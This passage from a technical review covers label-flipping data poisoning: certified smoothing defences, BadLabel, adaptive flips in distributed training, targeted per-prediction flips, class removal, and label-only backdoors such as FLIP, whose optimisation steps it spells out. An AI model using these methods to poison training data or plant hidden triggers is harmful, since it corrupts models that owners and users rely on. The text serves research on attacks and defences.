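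On Dogfish, the best results came from very little noise, with q = 0.0001. At that level, the KL formula requires the following to certify 23 flips:

*log(4p(1 − p)) ≤ −23 × 2 × 0.9998 × log(0.9999/0.0001) ≈ −424*

The losing share, 1 − p, must then be at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵. No amount of sampling could establish a share that small. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so it would round p to exactly 1. The tighter method still requires a losing share below about 5 × 10⁻⁹³.

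The numbers are this small because changing a secure prediction takes many simultaneous random flips. The chance that 46 particular labels all flip is 0.0001⁴⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸⁴. Rosenfeld and colleagues used a high-precision arithmetic library and report that the calculation soon became too slow for values of q below 0.0001.

### The defended and undefended figures

The table for MNIST 1/7 compares the undefended network with two versions of the defence. The undefended figures are the upper bounds from the previous section, and the defended ones are certified lower bounds.

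| Flips on MNIST 1/7 | Undefended, at most | Defended with q = 0.3, at least | Defended with q = 0.475, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.03% | 93.99% | 72.94% |
| 10 | 98.15% | 93.20% | 72.62% |
| 100 | 91.63% | 89.18% | 71.18% |
| 500 | 46.74% | 74.70% | 68.73% |
| 1,000 | 15.03% | 57.26% | 66.74% |
| 1,500 | 3.88% | 46.81% | 65.03% |
| 2,000 | 0.65% | 40.89% | 63.78% |

With 500 flips, the defended classifier keeps at least 74.70% accuracy, while the undefended one keeps at most 46.74%. The defended classifier is therefore more accurate by at least 27.96 percentage points, and a stronger attack on the undefended network could only widen this proven difference.

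With 100 flips, the undefended figure is instead the higher one, at 91.63% compared with 89.18% for the highest certified accuracy at any tested q. These figures do not show which classifier is more robust. The undefended network's true accuracy could be far below 91.63% because the attack was weak, and the defended classifier's could be above 89.18% because the proof is conservative.

The curves cross between 100 and 500 flips, but the crossing point depends on how good the attack and the proof are, as well as on the classifiers. A better attack on the undefended network would move the crossing point towards fewer flips. In the blog post, Rosenfeld describes the defence as vastly better than the undefended baseline, citing the figures near 4% of labels flipped. That description is fair for budgets of that size or larger, but the bounds don't support it for 100 flips or fewer. With no flips,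 the undefended network is better, at 99.1% against 94.5%.

On Dogfish, the undefended accuracy falls so quickly that the curves cross before 10 flips.

| Flips on Dogfish | Undefended, at most | Defended with q = 0.0001, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.67% | 89.50% |
| 10 | 29.33% | 86.67% |
| 25 | 0.50% | 80.83% |
| 50 | 0% | 71.50% |
| 75 | 0% | 62.33% |
| 100 | 0% | 51.67% |
| 150 | 0% | 32.67% |

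With 23 flips, the defence certifies 488 of the 600 test images (81.3%), while the attacks leave the undefended network classifying at most five correctly. In both cases, the attacker can choose a separate set of flips for each image, so the comparison is fair on this point.

### How much a constant answer achieves

A classifier that always gives the same answer would score about 50% on either two-class dataset, so it would also beat the undefended MNIST 1/7 network at 500 flips. Beating that network is therefore weak evidence of a good defence unless the defended classifier also scores above 50%.

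With q = 0.3, certified accuracy on MNIST 1/7 is above 50% at 1,000 flips but not at 1,500. On Dogfish it is just above 50% at 100 flips. The defence can still be useful when certified accuracy is lower, since the classifier may be accurate under a smaller attack or none.

With q = 0.475, the defence stays above 60% even with 2,000 flips, but its accuracy is already down to 72.94% with one. Part of the reason may be that heavy noise moves the classifier towards a constant answer. Averaged over the noise, the score is:

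*(1 − 2q) × (score without noise) + q × (sum of all the weights α)*

At q = 0.475, the first term is only 5% of the original score. If the weights sum to 1, the noise does not change which scores count as class 1. But if they sum to 0.95, which a penalty on large weights could easily cause, the original score has to reach 0.975 instead of 0.5 before the classifier predicts class 1. The classifier would then predict 0 for many images, almost regardless of their labels' influence.

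An owner must also choose q without knowing how many labels the attacker will flip. Taking the best column in each row of the MNIST table would combine results from two different classifiers and overstate what either one offers.

### Different features and different final layers

The defended and undefended classifiers differed in their features as well as in the added noise. For MNIST 1/7, Rosenfeld and colleagues gave the defended classifier 50 features from a small convolutional network trained on the other eight digits. They trained the undefended network on clean data, then froze all but its top layer.

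For Dogfish, the defended classifier used features from ResNet-50, a standard image network, which was trained on ImageNet after every picture labelled as a dog or a fish had been removed. The features were then compressed with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the main directions of variation. The undefended classifier used Inception features and was fitted by logistic regression instead of penalised least squares.

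These differences could favour either the defended or the undefended results. The defended classifiers used features that were not designed for their two classes, which should make them less accurate. But compressing the Dogfish features probably made that classifier harder to attack, because each label has less leverage when there are fewer features.

Without the penalty on large weights, the defended MNIST 1/7 classifier scored almost 100% on clean data but had much lower certified accuracy. The features were therefore good enough to separate ones from sevens, and the owner gives up several points of clean accuracy mainly in return for robustness. Certified accuracy on Dogfish also fell when Rosenfeld and colleagues replaced the ResNet features with simpler ones learned without labels from small image patches.

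On Dogfish, the noise has almost no effect on the predictions. With q = 0.0001, each draw flips an average of 0.18 of the 1,800 labels and has an 83.5% chance of flipping none. The unchanged labels therefore hold a majority of the vote, so the smoothed classifier gives the same answer as ordinary penalised least squares trained on whatever labels the attacker supplies. The robustness that smoothing proves comes from the features, the PCA and the penalised fit.

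The comparison therefore shows that one complete way of building a classifier is much more robust than another. To find out why, researchers would need to attack logistic regression and plain least squares on the same features as the defended classifier. Rosenfeld and colleagues ran their classifier with q = 0, but only to measure its clean accuracy. The least-squares attack would now be easy, because the proof by Mohgaonkar and colleagues that flipping the largest contributions first is optimal also applies to penalised least squares with fixed weights.

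### Attacking the defended classifier

Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked their own defence, again choosing separate flips for each test image. They flipped the labels that moved the weighted sum furthest towards the wrong answer, which is the best way to reduce the winning class's true share of the vote. They cautioned that this attack might not be the best one against the classifier as implemented, which relies on the Chernoff bound instead of the true share.

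On MNIST 1/7, accuracy after the attack was less than 10 percentage points above the certified accuracy, and the gap shrank as q decreased. With q = 0.3 and 500 flips, the true robust accuracy is therefore between 74.7% and about 85%. Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that the defended classifier's lead over the undefended one was larger when they compared attack results for both.

Their caution may be unnecessary. The published algorithm predicts class 1 when the score averaged over the noise is at least 0.5, and that average is another weighted sum of the labels. If λ is fixed, the optimal attack therefore flips the labels with the largest weights first. The gap would then come almost entirely from the proof. Rosenfeld and colleagues also suspected this, writing that the true robustness was probably closer to the attack results.

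The attack on the undefended networks had no such guarantee. Comparing only the attack results therefore probably understates the benefit of the defence, because the defence faced a near-optimal attack and the undefended networks faced a rough one.

Rosenfeld and colleagues report a close match between attack and certificate on Dogfish too, especially for small q. The KL formula alone could hardly produce this match, because when q is tiny it certifies only about half as many flips as a prediction can withstand. The published algorithm uses that formula, but the match suggests that the plotted Dogfish certificates came from the tighter method.

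### Ten classes

With K classes, the noise replaces a flipped label with one of the other K − 1 at random. The classifier computes a weighted sum for each class and uses Chernoff bounds to limit the chance that any rival beats the winner. The certificate becomes:

*r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − Kq/(K − 1)) log(q/((1 − q)(K − 1))))*

The table gives the certified accuracy on full MNIST and CIFAR-10 for one noise level each. A constant answer would score about 10%.

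| Flips | Full MNIST, q = 0.05 | CIFAR-10, q = 0.012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.95% | 71.80% |
| 10 | 54.86% | 71.58% |
| 100 | 49.54% | 62.34% |
| 200 | 41.60% | 44.93% |
| 300 | 34.00% | 25.20% |
| 400 | 26.33% | 12.01% |

MNIST is usually the easier dataset, but here it has lower accuracy than CIFAR-10 for small budgets, evidently because the CIFAR-10 classifier had better features. Rosenfeld and colleagues had no spare digits for learning MNIST features, so they used 30 components extracted from the images without labels. Levine and Feizi put the resulting classifier's clean accuracy at under 60%, while ordinary networks exceed 99% on MNIST. For CIFAR-10, Rosenfeld and colleagues took features from SimCLR, which trains a deep network on unlabelled images, and used PCA to reduce them to 128 numbers.

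On CIFAR-10, the defence certifies half of the test images against 175 flips, or 0.35% of the training labels, and more than 10% against up to 427 flips. The paper's text gives q = 0.12 for this result, but its table gives 0.012, which fits the figures better because accuracy at q = 0.1 falls to 50% well before 175 flips. Later in 2020, Levine and Feizi certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against more than 300 flips with a partition ensemble, which also allowed deep networks instead of a linear final layer.

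## Stronger attacks on accuracy and on single predictions, 2022 to 2026

The undefended classifiers of 2020 had two classes and fixed lower layers. From 2022, researchers also tried label flips on deep networks that learned every layer from the altered labels. The loss of accuracy ranged from almost none to nearly total, depending on how the attacker chose the labels and how many they could change.

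### A fixed relabelling rule

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used label flipping as a simple attack to compare with their own. The attacker copied some training images, gave the copies wrong labels by a fixed rule and added them to the clean data. On MNIST, the rule changed each digit y to 10 − y, so that ones became nines and twos became eights. (As written, it leaves fives unchanged and gives zeros a label that does not exist, so the code presumably treated zeros differently.)

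They then trained each model from scratch. The added copies came to 3% of the clean training data, or 1,260 images for MNIST and 1,050 for CIFAR-10.

| Image set | Model | Clean accuracy | With relabelled copies | With altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 92.35% | 90.83% | 89.56% |
| MNIST | Three-layer network | 98.04% | 97.99% | 96.54% |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 99.13% | 99.12% | 98.02% |
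| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network | 69.44% | 68.99% | 65.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 94.79% | 89.41% |

The last column shows the results of the paper's own attack, which trains a second network to alter the added images and keeps their correct labels. This attack lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by more than five percentage points, while the relabelled copies lowered it by 0.16 points. Poisoning of this size can therefore noticeably harm a deep network, even though choosing labels this way caused no noticeable harm here.

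The relabelled copies were a weak test of label flipping. The attacker chose which images to copy and how to label them without using any information about the network, and the original of every copied image stayed in the training set with its true label. Lu and colleagues also did not compare the rule with random relabelling.

They tried adding as many relabelled images as there were clean ones. Accuracy on MNIST fell by only 0.1 points for the three-layer network and 0.07 for the convolutional one, which they took as further evidence that networks resist massive label noise. The result is surprising if they were still using the fixed rule, because nearly every image would then appear once with its true label and once with the wrong label set by the rule, giving the network little basis for learning the true one. Random labels would explain the small drop better, because they would be spread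 over all the wrong classes, as in the experiments of Rolnick and colleagues.

### Flips chosen by watching a network train

BadLabel, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, uses a network to choose the flips. The attacker trains it on the clean labels and keeps a score z(i, j) for every image i and class j. Each score starts at 1 for the image's true class and 0 for the others. After each pass through the data, the attacker moves the scores against the gradient of the loss with respect to the labels. For the usual cross-entropy loss, this update works out as:

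*z(i, j) ← z(i, j) + α log p(i, j)*

Here p(i, j) is the probability that the network currently assigns to class j for image i, and α is a small step size. The attacker also rescales the scores after each pass. A class that repeatedly gets a low probability for an image ends up with a very low score. When training ends, the attacker takes the images with the lowest scores, up to the budget, and relabels each one with its lowest-scoring class.

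Scores, unlike labels, can change gradually, so using them avoids the obstacle that had made labels hard to optimise. The method also needs only one training run, of 120 passes for CIFAR-10, whereas the greedy search used on linear classifiers would need millions of runs on a dataset of that size. But BadLabel, like the "furthest first" rule for support vector machines, never retrains on the flipped labels, so it can't adjust later flips to the effect of earlier ones. FLIP, a 2023 method, also selects flips based on a network's training, but does so to plant a backdoor.

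Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network end to end on the flipped labels. The table gives the undefended network's peak accuracy on CIFAR-10 during training and its average accuracy over the last ten epochs.

| Labels flipped | Random flips, best | Random flips, end | BadLabel, best | BadLabel, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.21% | 82.55% | 76.76% | 75.31% |
| 40% | 79.90% | 64.79% | 58.79% | 55.72% |
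| 60% | 69.79% | 41.43% | 39.64% | 35.66% |
| 80% | 43.00% | 17.20% | 17.80% | 13.44% |

At the end of training, BadLabel lowers accuracy by 4 to 9 percentage points more than random flips do. The gap is much larger at the point in training when accuracy is highest, reaching 30 points with 60% of labels flipped. With random flips, the network learns the correct labels first and memorises the wrong ones later, so stopping early avoids much of the damage. BadLabel causes the network to fit the wrong labels first, so stopping early recovers little.

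The final accuracies under BadLabel are all slightly below the share of labels the attacker left unchanged. With 40% flipped, for example, 60% were still correct and the network scored 55.7%. This is roughly what would happen if the network learned each cluster of wrong labels as a rule and applied it to similar test images.

If the same proportion held for a 1% budget, flipping 500 labels would lower accuracy by only about one point. Zhang and colleagues did not test budgets that small. Their smallest was 20%, or 10,000 CIFAR-10 labels, and few attackers could change that many. BadLabel is therefore good evidence that the choice of labels matters, but it provides little evidence about what a small group of dishonest workers could do.

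Results were similar on other datasets. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy on MNIST at the end of training was 61.3% under BadLabel and 80.3% under random flips. On CIFAR-100, it was 34.9% under BadLabel and 46.3% under random flips. BadLabel also did more damage than simulated honest mistakes, in which images near the class boundaries were most likely to be mislabeled. With 40% of labels wrong in this way, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 74.1%.

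### Why methods for noisy labels failed

Zhang and colleagues also tested 11 training methods designed for noisy labels. With 40% random flips on CIFAR-10, their final accuracy ranged from 74.8% to 96.9%, well above the undefended network's 64.8%. Under BadLabel, it ranged from 44.1% to 64.2%, compared with 55.7% for the undefended network.

With 60% of labels flipped, nine of the 11 defences did worse than no defence. DivideMix, which separates the training data into probably clean and probably mislabelled examples, scored 94.6% under random flips and 16.2% under BadLabel.

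Several of these methods rely on networks usually learning correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones. An example with a high loss early in training is probably mislabelled, so the method corrects its label or ignores it. BadLabel reverses that order. Its wrong labels soon have lower losses than the correct ones, so a method that selects low-loss examples keeps the attacker's labels and discards correct ones.

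The defence looked strong only because nobody had tested it against the right flips. Another method, ProMix, still scored 94.6% when BadLabel changed 20% of the labels, but dropped to 44.1% at 40%.

### New flips at every training step

BadLabel's attacker chooses one fixed list of labels before training starts. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an attacker who can adapt during distributed training, where many workers compute updates on their own data and a central server averages them. A dishonest worker can see the model's current weights and choose new flips in every round.

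They derive the attack for softmax regression, which is logistic regression with more than two classes. The model has a list of weights for each class, and the gradient has a matching part for each. If an image has features x and the model gives class j probability pⱼ, the image contributes (pⱼ − 1)x to class j's part of the gradient when j is its label and pⱼx otherwise.

Changing the label from y to c therefore adds x to the part for class y, subtracts x from the part for class c and leaves the other parts unchanged, regardless of the probabilities.

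Let g be the average gradient that a batch of N images would have with clean labels, and gⱼ its part for class j. The attacker wants the poisoned gradient to point as far away from g as possible, so they make its inner product with g as small as they can. Changing one label from y to c lowers that inner product by:

*gain = (g_c · x − g_y · x) / N*

In each round, the attacker does the following:

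1. For each image they control, compute gⱼ · x for every class j.
2. Find the class with the highest value and calculate the gain from switching to it.
3. Flip the labels with the largest positive gains, up to the budget for that round.

Suppose the attacker controls three images and can flip two labels. The table gives gⱼ · x for each class, and the gain before dividing by N.

| Image | True class | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | New label | Gain |
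|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| B | 2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1 or 3 | 0.3 |
| C | 3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |

The attacker flips A and C. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so an update with the correct labels would have raised image A's score for class 1 and lowered its score for class 2. The attacker chooses the images that would have pushed the update most strongly in the right direction.

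Because the server averages the gradients, each flip contributes separately and the gains add up, so choosing the flips with the largest gains is optimal. This proof covers only one training step of softmax regression with a server that takes a plain average. It does not show that the attack produces the worst possible final model, because the flips that most damage a single update may not be the ones that lower accuracy most after many rounds.

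El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested the rule on MNIST and CIFAR-10, scaling every image to the same overall size. They attacked softmax regression and a two-layer network trained end to end. For the two-layer network, the rule treats the lower layer's outputs as fixed features during each step, so it ignores how a flip changes that layer. Their evidence that the attack works on such networks is entirely empirical, and they did not test a convolutional network.

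They plot the results without tabulating them. The chosen flips generally lowered accuracy more than an equal number of random ones, and the damage was visible at small budgets. They claim "substantial accuracy degradation" in the abstract for budgets as small as 5% of the labels in each round. The scaling probably helps, because without it the images with the largest pixel values can dominate the ranking and reduce the advantage over random flips.

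A 5% budget here allows many more changes than flipping 5% of the labels in a stored dataset, because the attacker can flip different labels in every round. Twenty passes through the data would be enough to mislabel every image once. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi give compromised labelling tools and dishonest crowd workers as practical examples, but such attackers would usually submit each label once, without seeing the model. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker without access to the model could choose flips using a substitute model trained on the attacker's own data. They expect this to be less effective and do not test it.

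The damage also depends on how many images the attacker can access. An attacker can change 5% of the labels by controlling 5% of the data and flipping every label in it, or by controlling 50% and flipping a tenth. In a test on MNIST zeros and ones, wider access was often more damaging for the same number of flips. A larger pool is more likely to contain the images whose flipped labels do the most harm. Ten crowd workers who each mislabel a few well-chosen images could therefore do more damage than one who mislabels every image.

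Servers can also defend against attacks by replacing the average with a median, or by dropping the most extreme updates. The attack still worked against both methods on the two-layer network. With budgets from 5% to 45%, it was nearly as effective as an attack called Little-is-Enough, in which dishonest workers can send any update. Updates based on real images with wrong labels don't look unusual enough to discard. On average, their size was within 3% of the honest updates' size.

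### How few labels change one prediction

Changing a single prediction can take far fewer flips if the labels are chosen well. Yang and colleagues, whose influence-based method for logistic regression appeared earlier, estimated the smallest set of labels that would have to be flipped to change each test prediction. These sets averaged 67 of 21,120 labels for loan records, 139 of 6,920 for film reviews and 49 of 9,632 for hate speech.

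Getting the same effect by removing examples would have required removing 440, 637 and 412 of them. This agrees with the earlier calculation that flipping the label of an example the model fits well has much more influence than deleting it.

The retraining tests described earlier contradict the abstract's claim that relabelling under 2% of the training data "can always flip a prediction". The results don't cover end-to-end training, because only a logistic regression learned from the changed labels, even when its features came from BERT, a neural language model.

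They also added random label errors to the training data before searching. As the share of errors rose from zero to 30%, accuracy hardly fell, but clearly fewer further changes were needed to overturn a prediction. Single predictions can therefore become easier to attack even when ordinary accuracy barely changes.

In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) retrained whole networks to find out whether biased labels could have decided someone's outcome, such as a credit decision. Their search is the same as in a per-image attack, but their data are tables of personal records, not images.

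The attack ranks the training labels for each test case in two ways. The first ranking uses the size of each label's weight in a linear regression's prediction, much like the weighted sum in the 2020 defence. The second compares which neurons the network activates for the test case and for each training example. The attack averages the two rankings, flips the top label, retrains the network and checks the prediction, then tries larger sets of labels until the budget runs out. Because the linear ranking ignores the sign of each weight, it may sometimes favour flips that push the prediction the wrong way, and a better ranking might succeed more often.

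The experiments covered 200 test cases from each of four datasets and allowed flips of up to 0.1% of the training labels. Each method had ten attempts at each number of flips.

| Dataset | Ranked flips | Random flips | Nearest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compas (reoffending) | 27 of 200 | 10 of 200 | 5 of 200 |
| Default (credit) | 18 of 200 | 5 of 200 | 8 of 200 |
| Bank (marketing) | 24 of 200 | 9 of 200 | 11 of 200 |
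| Adult (income) | 44 of 200 | 15 of 200 | 15 of 200 |

The ranked flips changed between 9% and 22% of predictions, two to four times as many as random flips did. Retraining a network can change a borderline prediction for reasons that have little to do with the flipped labels, but that would also happen with random flips, so it can't explain the whole difference.

On three smaller datasets, Kim and colleagues allowed only one flip and tried every eligible label, retraining the network each time. A single flip could change 65 of the 313 predictions (about one in five). This count is exact for these networks and labels, whereas a weak attack could have missed some of those predictions. Their ranking found 61 of the 65 while trying at most about a tenth of the eligible labels, compared with 31 for choosing labels at random and 28 for choosing the nearest examples.

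These counts would probably be higher for an ordinary attacker, who could flip any label. Kim and colleagues considered only test cases and training labels that met conditions related to fairness, such as belonging to the same protected group.

Influence functions were too slow to be a practical alternative here. On one of the small datasets, four versions took from just under one hour to 70 hours per test case, before any retraining, while the combined ranking took less than a tenth of a second. Retraining would still be a serious obstacle for large image networks.

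### Removing one class

An attacker can also target a whole class, for example by making a classifier classify trucks as cars. If the class is rare, total accuracy may barely change.

Total accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, weighted by each class's share of the test set. If a class has share β, misclassifying every example of it can lower total accuracy by at most β. This limit is 50 percentage points for Dogfish and 10 for CIFAR-10, so the model's owner would notice such a loss. For a class that makes up 3% of the data, the loss could be smaller than the normal variation between training runs.

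In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) tested this on recordings of Melbourne traffic. The classifier is a small convolutional network trained end to end on spectrograms, which are images of how a sound's frequencies change over time. Of about 9,600 clips, 84.4% are of cars and 2.7% are of trucks.

The attack relabelled 48 randomly chosen truck clips as cars, which is 0.5% of the dataset but about 26% of the roughly 182 truck clips used for training. The network then classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, averaged over three runs, compared with almost none before the attack. Total accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

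Dahme did not compare this with flips spread over the whole dataset. Of 48 labels picked at random from all the clips, only about one would belong to a truck, so random flips would be unlikely to have the same effect. The attack is targeted only in its choice of the two classes and does not select the most influential truck clips.

The arithmetic of the bound is sound, but some of the experiment's results are puzzling. If the clean network had classified every truck correctly, misclassifying 95.7% of them should have lowered total accuracy by about 2.6 points, yet the reported accuracy did not drop. Perhaps the clean network already misclassified many trucks as something other than cars, or the poisoned network did better on other classes.

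The size of the collapse is also hard to explain. About 134 truck clips kept their correct label, nearly three times as many as were mislabeled as cars. Dahme suggests that too few clean examples remained for the network to learn what a truck sounds like. The results also include a run with 192 flipped truck labels, more than the training set contains. Another group would need to repeat the experiment before anyone relied on the figure of 48.

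Total accuracy is a poor way to detect the attack, because answering "car" for every clip would score about 84%, only three points below the trained network. Checking accuracy on each class separately would reveal the attack immediately, provided the owner has enough correctly labelled trucks to test.

### Training that expects bad labels

Zhang and colleagues proposed Robust DivideMix, a defence against their own attack, BadLabel. After a few passes of training, BadLabel's wrong labels have lower losses than the correct labels. The defence shifts every label slightly in the direction that raises its loss. The losses on the wrong labels rise more and overtake those on the correct ones.

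The owner can then pick out a mostly clean set of examples. The method drops the suspect labels from the remaining images and trains the network on them as unlabelled data. The table compares the method with the undefended network and ordinary DivideMix at the end of training on CIFAR-10.

| Labels flipped by BadLabel | Undefended | DivideMix | Robust DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75.31% | 82.13% | 91.76% |
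| 40% | 55.72% | 57.65% | 85.96% |
| 60% | 35.66% | 16.21% | 73.29% |
| 80% | 13.44% | 6.12% | 25.20% |

The improvement is large, but it depends on knowing something about the attack. The owner has to choose how far to shift the labels, and a real owner would not know which value to pick. Zhang and colleagues used different values for different shares of flipped labels. With the value they used for random flips, accuracy under 60% BadLabel was 45.0% instead of 73.3%.

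BadLabel's flips were also not tailored to this defence. An adaptive attacker could look for wrong labels whose losses rise more slowly when the owner shifts the labels. These results are therefore upper bounds on the robustness of Robust DivideMix, and they may be loose.

FLORAL, which Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach published in 2025, uses adversarial training, in which the learner trains against an attack instead of trying to filter out its effects afterwards. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi describe it as a defence for two-class problems, based on support vector machines and aimed at attacks on overall accuracy. It is therefore closer to the linear classifiers of the 2010s than to a deep network trained end to end. Even if it outperformed an undefended support vector machine, that would not show that the same training protects a deep network.

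### The 2020 benchmarks

None of these works repeats the 2020 attacks on MNIST 1/7 and Dogfish with a stronger method. Lu and colleagues list several earlier attacks on the same two datasets, but those attacks add new examples and aim to lower the overall accuracy of linear classifiers. The results of those attacks don't show how many label flips are needed to change each prediction.

The newer attacks do not improve the 2020 bounds indirectly either, because a stronger attack on an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 does not support definite conclusions about a final layer trained on fixed MNIST features. The 91.63% figure for MNIST 1/7 with 100 flips still comes from only one rough attack.

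A new attempt would need little computing power, because only the final layer has to be refitted. An attacker could start from the flips found in 2020, then repeatedly swap a flipped label for an unflipped one and keep any swap that moves the prediction further towards the wrong class. Researchers could also run BadLabel on the same two datasets to measure the accuracy of a single poisoned model, which the 2020 results do not include.

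## Backdoors planted through labels alone, and audits that look for them, 2023 to 2026

The attacks described so far cause mistakes on ordinary images. A backdoor attacker wants mistakes only on images that carry a trigger, and until 2023 nearly every backdoor method put the trigger into some of the training images. An attacker who controls only the labels can't do that, so the network has to learn its response to the trigger from unaltered images.

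### Ordinary objects as a trigger

In *Clean-Image Backdoor*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) attacked multi-label classifiers, which list everything in a picture instead of choosing one class. The attacker picks a combination of objects as the trigger, finds the training images that already contain all of them, and changes one label on each. Depending on the change, the trained network will miss an object, report one that isn't there, or mistake one for another.

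For COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, the trigger was a person, a car and a traffic light in the same picture. These pictures made up 1.5% of the training set, and the attacker deleted "traffic light" from their labels. For two versions of Pascal VOC, a smaller set, the trigger was a person and a car, which appeared together in 5% of the images. The attacker deleted "car" from the labels of those images.

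The poisoned networks missed the chosen object in 85.0% to 96.1% of the test images that contained the trigger. On clean images, their mean average precision, a standard measure for multi-label classifiers, fell by at most 1.5 points. Networks trained on clean labels also missed the object in 9.4% to 36.6% of the trigger images, so Chen and colleagues counted only images that the clean network had classified correctly.

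Longer combinations of trigger objects worked less well because many training images contained only some of the objects, and the network learned the right answer from those images' correct labels.

This kind of trigger is awkward to use because the attacker needs a scene containing the right objects and can't just add a pattern to any picture. The method also depends on images having several labels. Jha and colleagues point out that with one label per image, it reduces to relabelling random images of one class.

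### How labels can teach a pattern that no image contains

Jha and colleagues designed FLIP (Flipping Labels to Inject Poison) to plant a backdoor activated by a trigger of the attacker's choice, such as a faint wave pattern across the whole picture.

A small example shows why this is possible. Suppose a linear classifier is learning from two trucks with features (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). The first number measures how much the image looks like a truck, and the second how much it happens to resemble the trigger. The attacker relabels the first truck as a deer and leaves the second alone. If the classifier currently gives each image a 0.5 probability of being a deer, one training step changes the weights for "deer" in proportion to:

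*(1 − 0.5) × (1, 0.2) + (0 − 0.5) × (1, −0.2) = (0, 0.2)*

The truck parts cancel and the trigger parts add up, so a truck with the full trigger now gets a higher score for "deer", even though neither training image contained the trigger.

The example suggests flipping the images that look most like the trigger. Jha and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 by ranking images by their pixel similarity to the wave pattern. After 1,000 flips, the network classified 17.9% of triggered trucks as deer, compared with 16.2% when the attacker relabelled trucks at random. Pixel similarity is evidently a poor guide to what a deep network will learn. FLIP instead looks for labels that push the network's weights in the right direction, in three steps:

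1. Train "expert" networks with an ordinary backdoor. The attacker copies all 5,000 training trucks, adds the trigger to the copies, labels them "deer" and trains on the enlarged dataset. The main experiments used 50 experts, each trained for 20 passes, and saved their weights along the way. The victim never receives these networks.
2. Optimise soft labels for the clean images. A soft label divides its probability among the classes, so it can change gradually. The attacker takes saved expert weights θ and makes two separate training steps from them. One uses a batch that includes triggered images and leads to weights θ′. The other uses clean versions of the same images, with the soft labels, and leads to weights φ. The attacker adjusts the soft labels to reduce *‖θ′ − φ‖² / ‖θ′ − θ‖²*, and repeats this from many saved points.
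3. Round the result to hard labels. Each image's score is the value for its most favoured wrong class minus the value for its true class, using the raw numbers behind the soft label. The attacker flips the images with the highest scores, up to the budget, and gives each one its most favoured wrong class.

If φ equalled θ′ at every training step, a victim who trained on clean images with the soft labels would get an exact copy of the expert. The match is never perfect, and rounding the labels makes it worse, but enough of the backdoor survives for the attack to work.

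Step 2 needs little computation because it differentiates through only one training step at a time. Jha and colleagues estimate that an attacker using a single expert could prepare the labels in under an hour on one graphics processor. With one expert, flipping 1,000 labels still gave a success rate of 98.0%.

Step 3 does not restrict the flips to trucks or the new labels to "deer". Dey and Islam found that 1,297 of the 1,500 flipped images were trucks and 1,209 of the new labels were "deer". An owner who checked only trucks labelled as deer would miss several hundred of the changes.

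### Clean accuracy and attack success on undefended networks

The table gives clean accuracy and attack success for the wave trigger on ResNet-32, a 32-layer residual network trained end to end on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary test images, and attack success is the share of truck images with the trigger that the network classifies as deer.

| Flips | Share of labels | FLIP, clean accuracy | FLIP, attack success | Random trucks, clean accuracy | Random trucks, attack success |
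|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 92.38% | 0.1% | | |
| 150 | 0.3% | 92.26% | 12.4% | | |
| 300 | 0.6% | 92.09% | 54.9% | | |
| 500 | 1% | 91.73% | 87.2% | 91.71% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 90.68% | 99.4% | 90.95% | 16.2% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 89.87% | 99.8% | 90.04% | 23.0% |
| 5,000 | 10% | | | 82.97% | 94.9% |

The apparent backdoor in the last row comes from flipping 5,000 labels, which is every truck in the training set. That network has almost certainly learned to classify trucks as deer with or without the trigger. Its clean accuracy fell by 9.4 points, close to the 10 points it would lose by misclassifying every image in one of the ten classes.

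With 1,000 FLIP flips, clean accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. Even if the entire loss came from trucks, only about 17% of them would be newly misclassified, unless the network also improved on other classes. The trigger must therefore be responsible for most of the 99.4%.

Success varied widely with the trigger and the network. The next table gives results for 1,000 flips.

| Image set | Network | Trigger | Clean accuracy, no flips | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
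|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | Wave | 92.38% | 90.68% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | Patch in each corner | 92.52% | 90.80% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | Three pixels | 92.57% | 90.00% | 21.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Wave | 94.09% | 92.73% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | Wave | 93.00% | 91.11% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32 | Wave | 78.96% | 77.61% | 82.2% |

The corner patches needed even fewer flips than the wave, reaching 95.3% success with 300. The three-pixel trigger was much harder to plant, probably because unaltered images rarely contain anything like it.

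### A low success rate can mean a poor choice of flips

The low success rate on VGG-19, an older and much larger design, may come from a weak attack rather than a robust network.

A weak attack can make a network look more resistant than it is, as happened with ResNet-18. With 1,500 flips, the first set of labels, prepared using ResNet-18 experts, achieved 82.4% success on a ResNet-18 victim. Labels prepared using ResNet-32 experts achieved 98.0%, even though they were meant for a different network. When the victim also used a different training algorithm from the attacker's, 1,000 of the ResNet-32 flips achieved 99.2%.

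On VGG-19, the labels made for ResNet-32 did no better than the labels made for VGG-19 (47.5% with 1,000 flips). Either VGG-19 is harder to backdoor this way or nobody has found the right flips yet.

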